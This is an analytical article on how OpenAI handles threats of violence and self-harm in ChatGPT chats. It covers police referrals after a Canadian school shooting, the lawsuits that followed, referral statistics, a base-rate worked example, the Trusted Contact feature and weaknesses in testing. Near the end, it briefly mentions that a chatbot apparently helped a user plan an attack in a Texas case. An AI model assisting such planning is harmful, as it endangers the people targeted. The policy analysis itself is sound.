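Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had already made its referral criteria "more flexible". A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

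This is an improvement, because few people who plan an attack are likely to type out all three details. But the risk must still be imminent, and OpenAI has not defined how soon that is. Global News asked when the new criteria took effect, having received no answer to similar questions the day before. If the criteria changed before February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence, which might have brought the case to the police in time.

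O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. In April, Altman wrote to the town to apologize for not alerting the police. Fortune (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April. Witnesses, including pupils and staff of the school, filed another 30 in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Three days later, the province announced its own suit (Mall, *B.C. is filing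 lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). It wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services, and to release the chat logs (*OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*).

The September complaints allege that a safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it to protect the brand. They also claim the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The Canadian Press noted in early September that no court had tested the claims.

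In October 2026 OpenAI announced some milder steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. These steps need much less evidence than a call to the police, because a harmless user loses only a conversation or an answer if the system is wrong. But OpenAI gets no more evidence from a chat once it ends, so a reviewer should look at the case soon afterwards.

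### From 15 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases to the police in a typical year, Mint reports. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, its investigators argued for many more referrals, while its legal team argued for more privacy. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made over 200 referrals, a rate of about 800 a year, or at least 27 times the old one. Referrals are still rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, which works out to about one referral a year for every 1.1 million users.

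The increase could mean that OpenAI lowered its threshold, that its software improved, or that more people made threats. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned specific people or how many led to arrests. Nobody outside the company can calculate the predictive value without knowing what the police found. The 200 referrals could include 180 real threats or 20. Even a detailed count of referrals would not show the threats that OpenAI missed.

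OpenAI claims that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and links to two news reports in support. One is about a Brazilian farmer who had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and then himself. He exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months, according to BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him in June 2026.

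Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı*, citing BBC News Brasil, reports that police found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances at the father's home. He denies he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says the messages were meaningless. He had not been charged when a court released him after 54 days because of delays in the investigation. The court required electronic monitoring and ordered him to stay away from the boy. The police had received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had steered the conversation.

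The intervention may have been justified and saved a child, or it may have needlessly deprived a man of his freedom for 54 days. The case also shows how hard it is to separate self-harm from threats to others, because he talked about both.

The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, probably that of a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He received eight years' probation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. This looks like a much clearer success because he had named a victim and a deadline.

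OpenAI publishes other figures that are easy to confuse with its referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. It also lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation, which American law requires.

### What a second look achieves

An illustrative calculation shows why OpenAI has people check the software's flags. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 will attack someone this year. The software flags 90% of the attackers and 0.01% of everyone else. Reviewers forward 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users.

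| Stage | Real attackers | Other people | Share who are real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the automated flag | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

If the company reported every flag, more than 99 reports in 100 would be about someone harmless. Having people review the flags first would raise the share of reports that are about attackers from about 1% to 45%, but the company would miss 90 more attackers. About 276 flags would arrive each day, and a dozen people could review them at 20 minutes each.

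The result depends heavily on how many attackers there are, which nobody knows. If there were 100 instead of 1,000, the company would report 81 of them along with the same 1,000 harmless people, and the predictive value would fall to 7.5%. With 1,000 attackers, reporting is worthwhile overall if a correct report does at least 1.2 times as much good as a needless one does harm. With 100 attackers, a correct report would have to do more than 12 times as much good. That is still plausible when lives are at stake, but the harm from needless reports would matter much more.

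The reviewers' figures are also optimistic, since people can repeat the software's mistake, as happened with the crisp packet in Baltimore. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that besides reading the message itself, his investigators check where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere, and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. These checks improve the investigators' judgement, but they also require looking further into the lives of people, most of whom are harmless.

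### Trusted Contact

For adults at risk of self-harm, OpenAI introduced an alternative to calling the authorities in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
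3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way and that it would be good to check in. The message includes no transcript or details of the chat.

The design is a good example of consent given in advance. The consent is specific, and the user gives it while well and chooses who will be alerted. A mistaken alert also does fairly little harm, since a friend might simply call and learn that the user was writing a song. The contact can learn things from that call that OpenAI could never learn from the text.

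It also has limits. An hour is too long for someone who has already taken an overdose, so ChatGPT still has to urge people to contact emergency services. The most isolated people may have nobody to name. The user can remove the contact at any time, presumably including the hour after ChatGPT warns that it may send a message, so someone intent on suicide could use that hour to cancel the alert. OpenAI could offer an optional setting that delays any removal by a day, for people who know that they push others away in a crisis.

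### Testing with words instead of dummies

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation that tested parts of this system, found failures in five areas in October 2026. Parents often received alerts late or not at all when teenagers had worrying conversations about self-harm, depression or eating disorders, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026).

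Those missed emergencies are serious, but a test that counted only them would give a perfect score to a system that alerted parents to every gloomy message. Teenagers would soon stop writing such messages, or unlink their parents' accounts if they could.

OpenAI's own results have a similar gap. The company reported that GPT-5, a model from 2025, gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o, and that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Neither figure measures how often a model mistook an ordinary message for a crisis.

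A better test would measure misses and false flags on the same version of the software, as the Tulsa researchers did for light aircraft. Clinicians and threat assessors could write conversations that call for an alert. Testers could then run the software on those and on a large sample of ordinary conversations, including crime fiction, history homework and angry remarks about an ex. By the rule of three, 300 staged crises without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1%. Supporting the 99.99% specificity in the example would take 30,000 ordinary users without a false flag, which is a small sample for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

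The reviewers need testing as well. A second team could reread a random sample of the cases they dismissed, which is the only practical way to estimate, before somebody gets hurt, how many threats they miss. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it has not said which measures the report will include. The most useful ones would be the number of flags that reviewers dismissed and what the police found after each referral.

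### Arguments for a lower and a higher threshold

The case for reporting more people is that a killing is far worse than a needless visit from the police. Suppose a referral would prevent one planned killing in five. By the threshold formula, a company that refers a user only when the chance of a killing is above 10% treats a death as 45 times as bad as a needless referral. Few people would accept that ratio if a needless referral meant just an awkward phone call.

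OpenAI has said that it worries about the distress to a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced. Armed officers may also misjudge the situation, and the Brazilian case shows that a referral can lead to weeks in custody. So the right threshold for reporting someone depends on what the police do next. If a trained analyst first checked for weapons and earlier incidents, and someone then rang or visited without drawing a gun, the company could justifiably report people at a much lower probability. It should also send the chatbot's side of the conversation and say how uncertain it is.

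Raising the threshold for police referrals protects less privacy than it seems to, although privacy is the usual argument for raising it. In the example, the company reports 1,000 harmless people to the police, but its staff read the conversations of 100,000. Anyone who objects to strangers reading private chats should care at least as much about the threshold for the automated flag.

People may also stop confiding in the chatbot. This would hurt harmless users who need to talk and make the system less effective, because an attacker who knows that OpenAI reports threats can use a model that runs on his own computer, where no company can read what he types. If half the attackers did that, the share that the company reports would fall from 81% to about 40%. People still confide in therapists, who also have to report some dangers, but clients usually know roughly what a therapist must report,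 whereas a ChatGPT user has only the words "imminent and credible" to go by. Publishing examples of what does and does not lead to a referral would probably reassure far more people than it would help to evade detection.

Former OpenAI investigator Tim Marple thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. He wants a law that would make chatbot companies report suspicious activity, as banks do. Mike German, a former FBI agent, replies that more reports could overwhelm the police. In the example, if companies passed on every flag, the police would get about 100,900 reports a year, with fewer than one in 100 about a real attacker, which supports German's view. Zadig believes companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats but opposes a legal one. He fears a legal obligation could make companies agents of the government and turn their investigations into unconstitutional searches.

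Marple's other argument, that OpenAI was reluctant to hand over evidence that could reflect badly on its technology, is harder to answer. A chat log that shows a user planning an attack may also show the chatbot helping, as in the Texas case. The company therefore has a reason to stay silent besides the user's privacy, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case. An independent auditor could read a sample of the cases the company chose not to report. That would expose a biased threshold without sending thousands of harmless people's conversations to the police.
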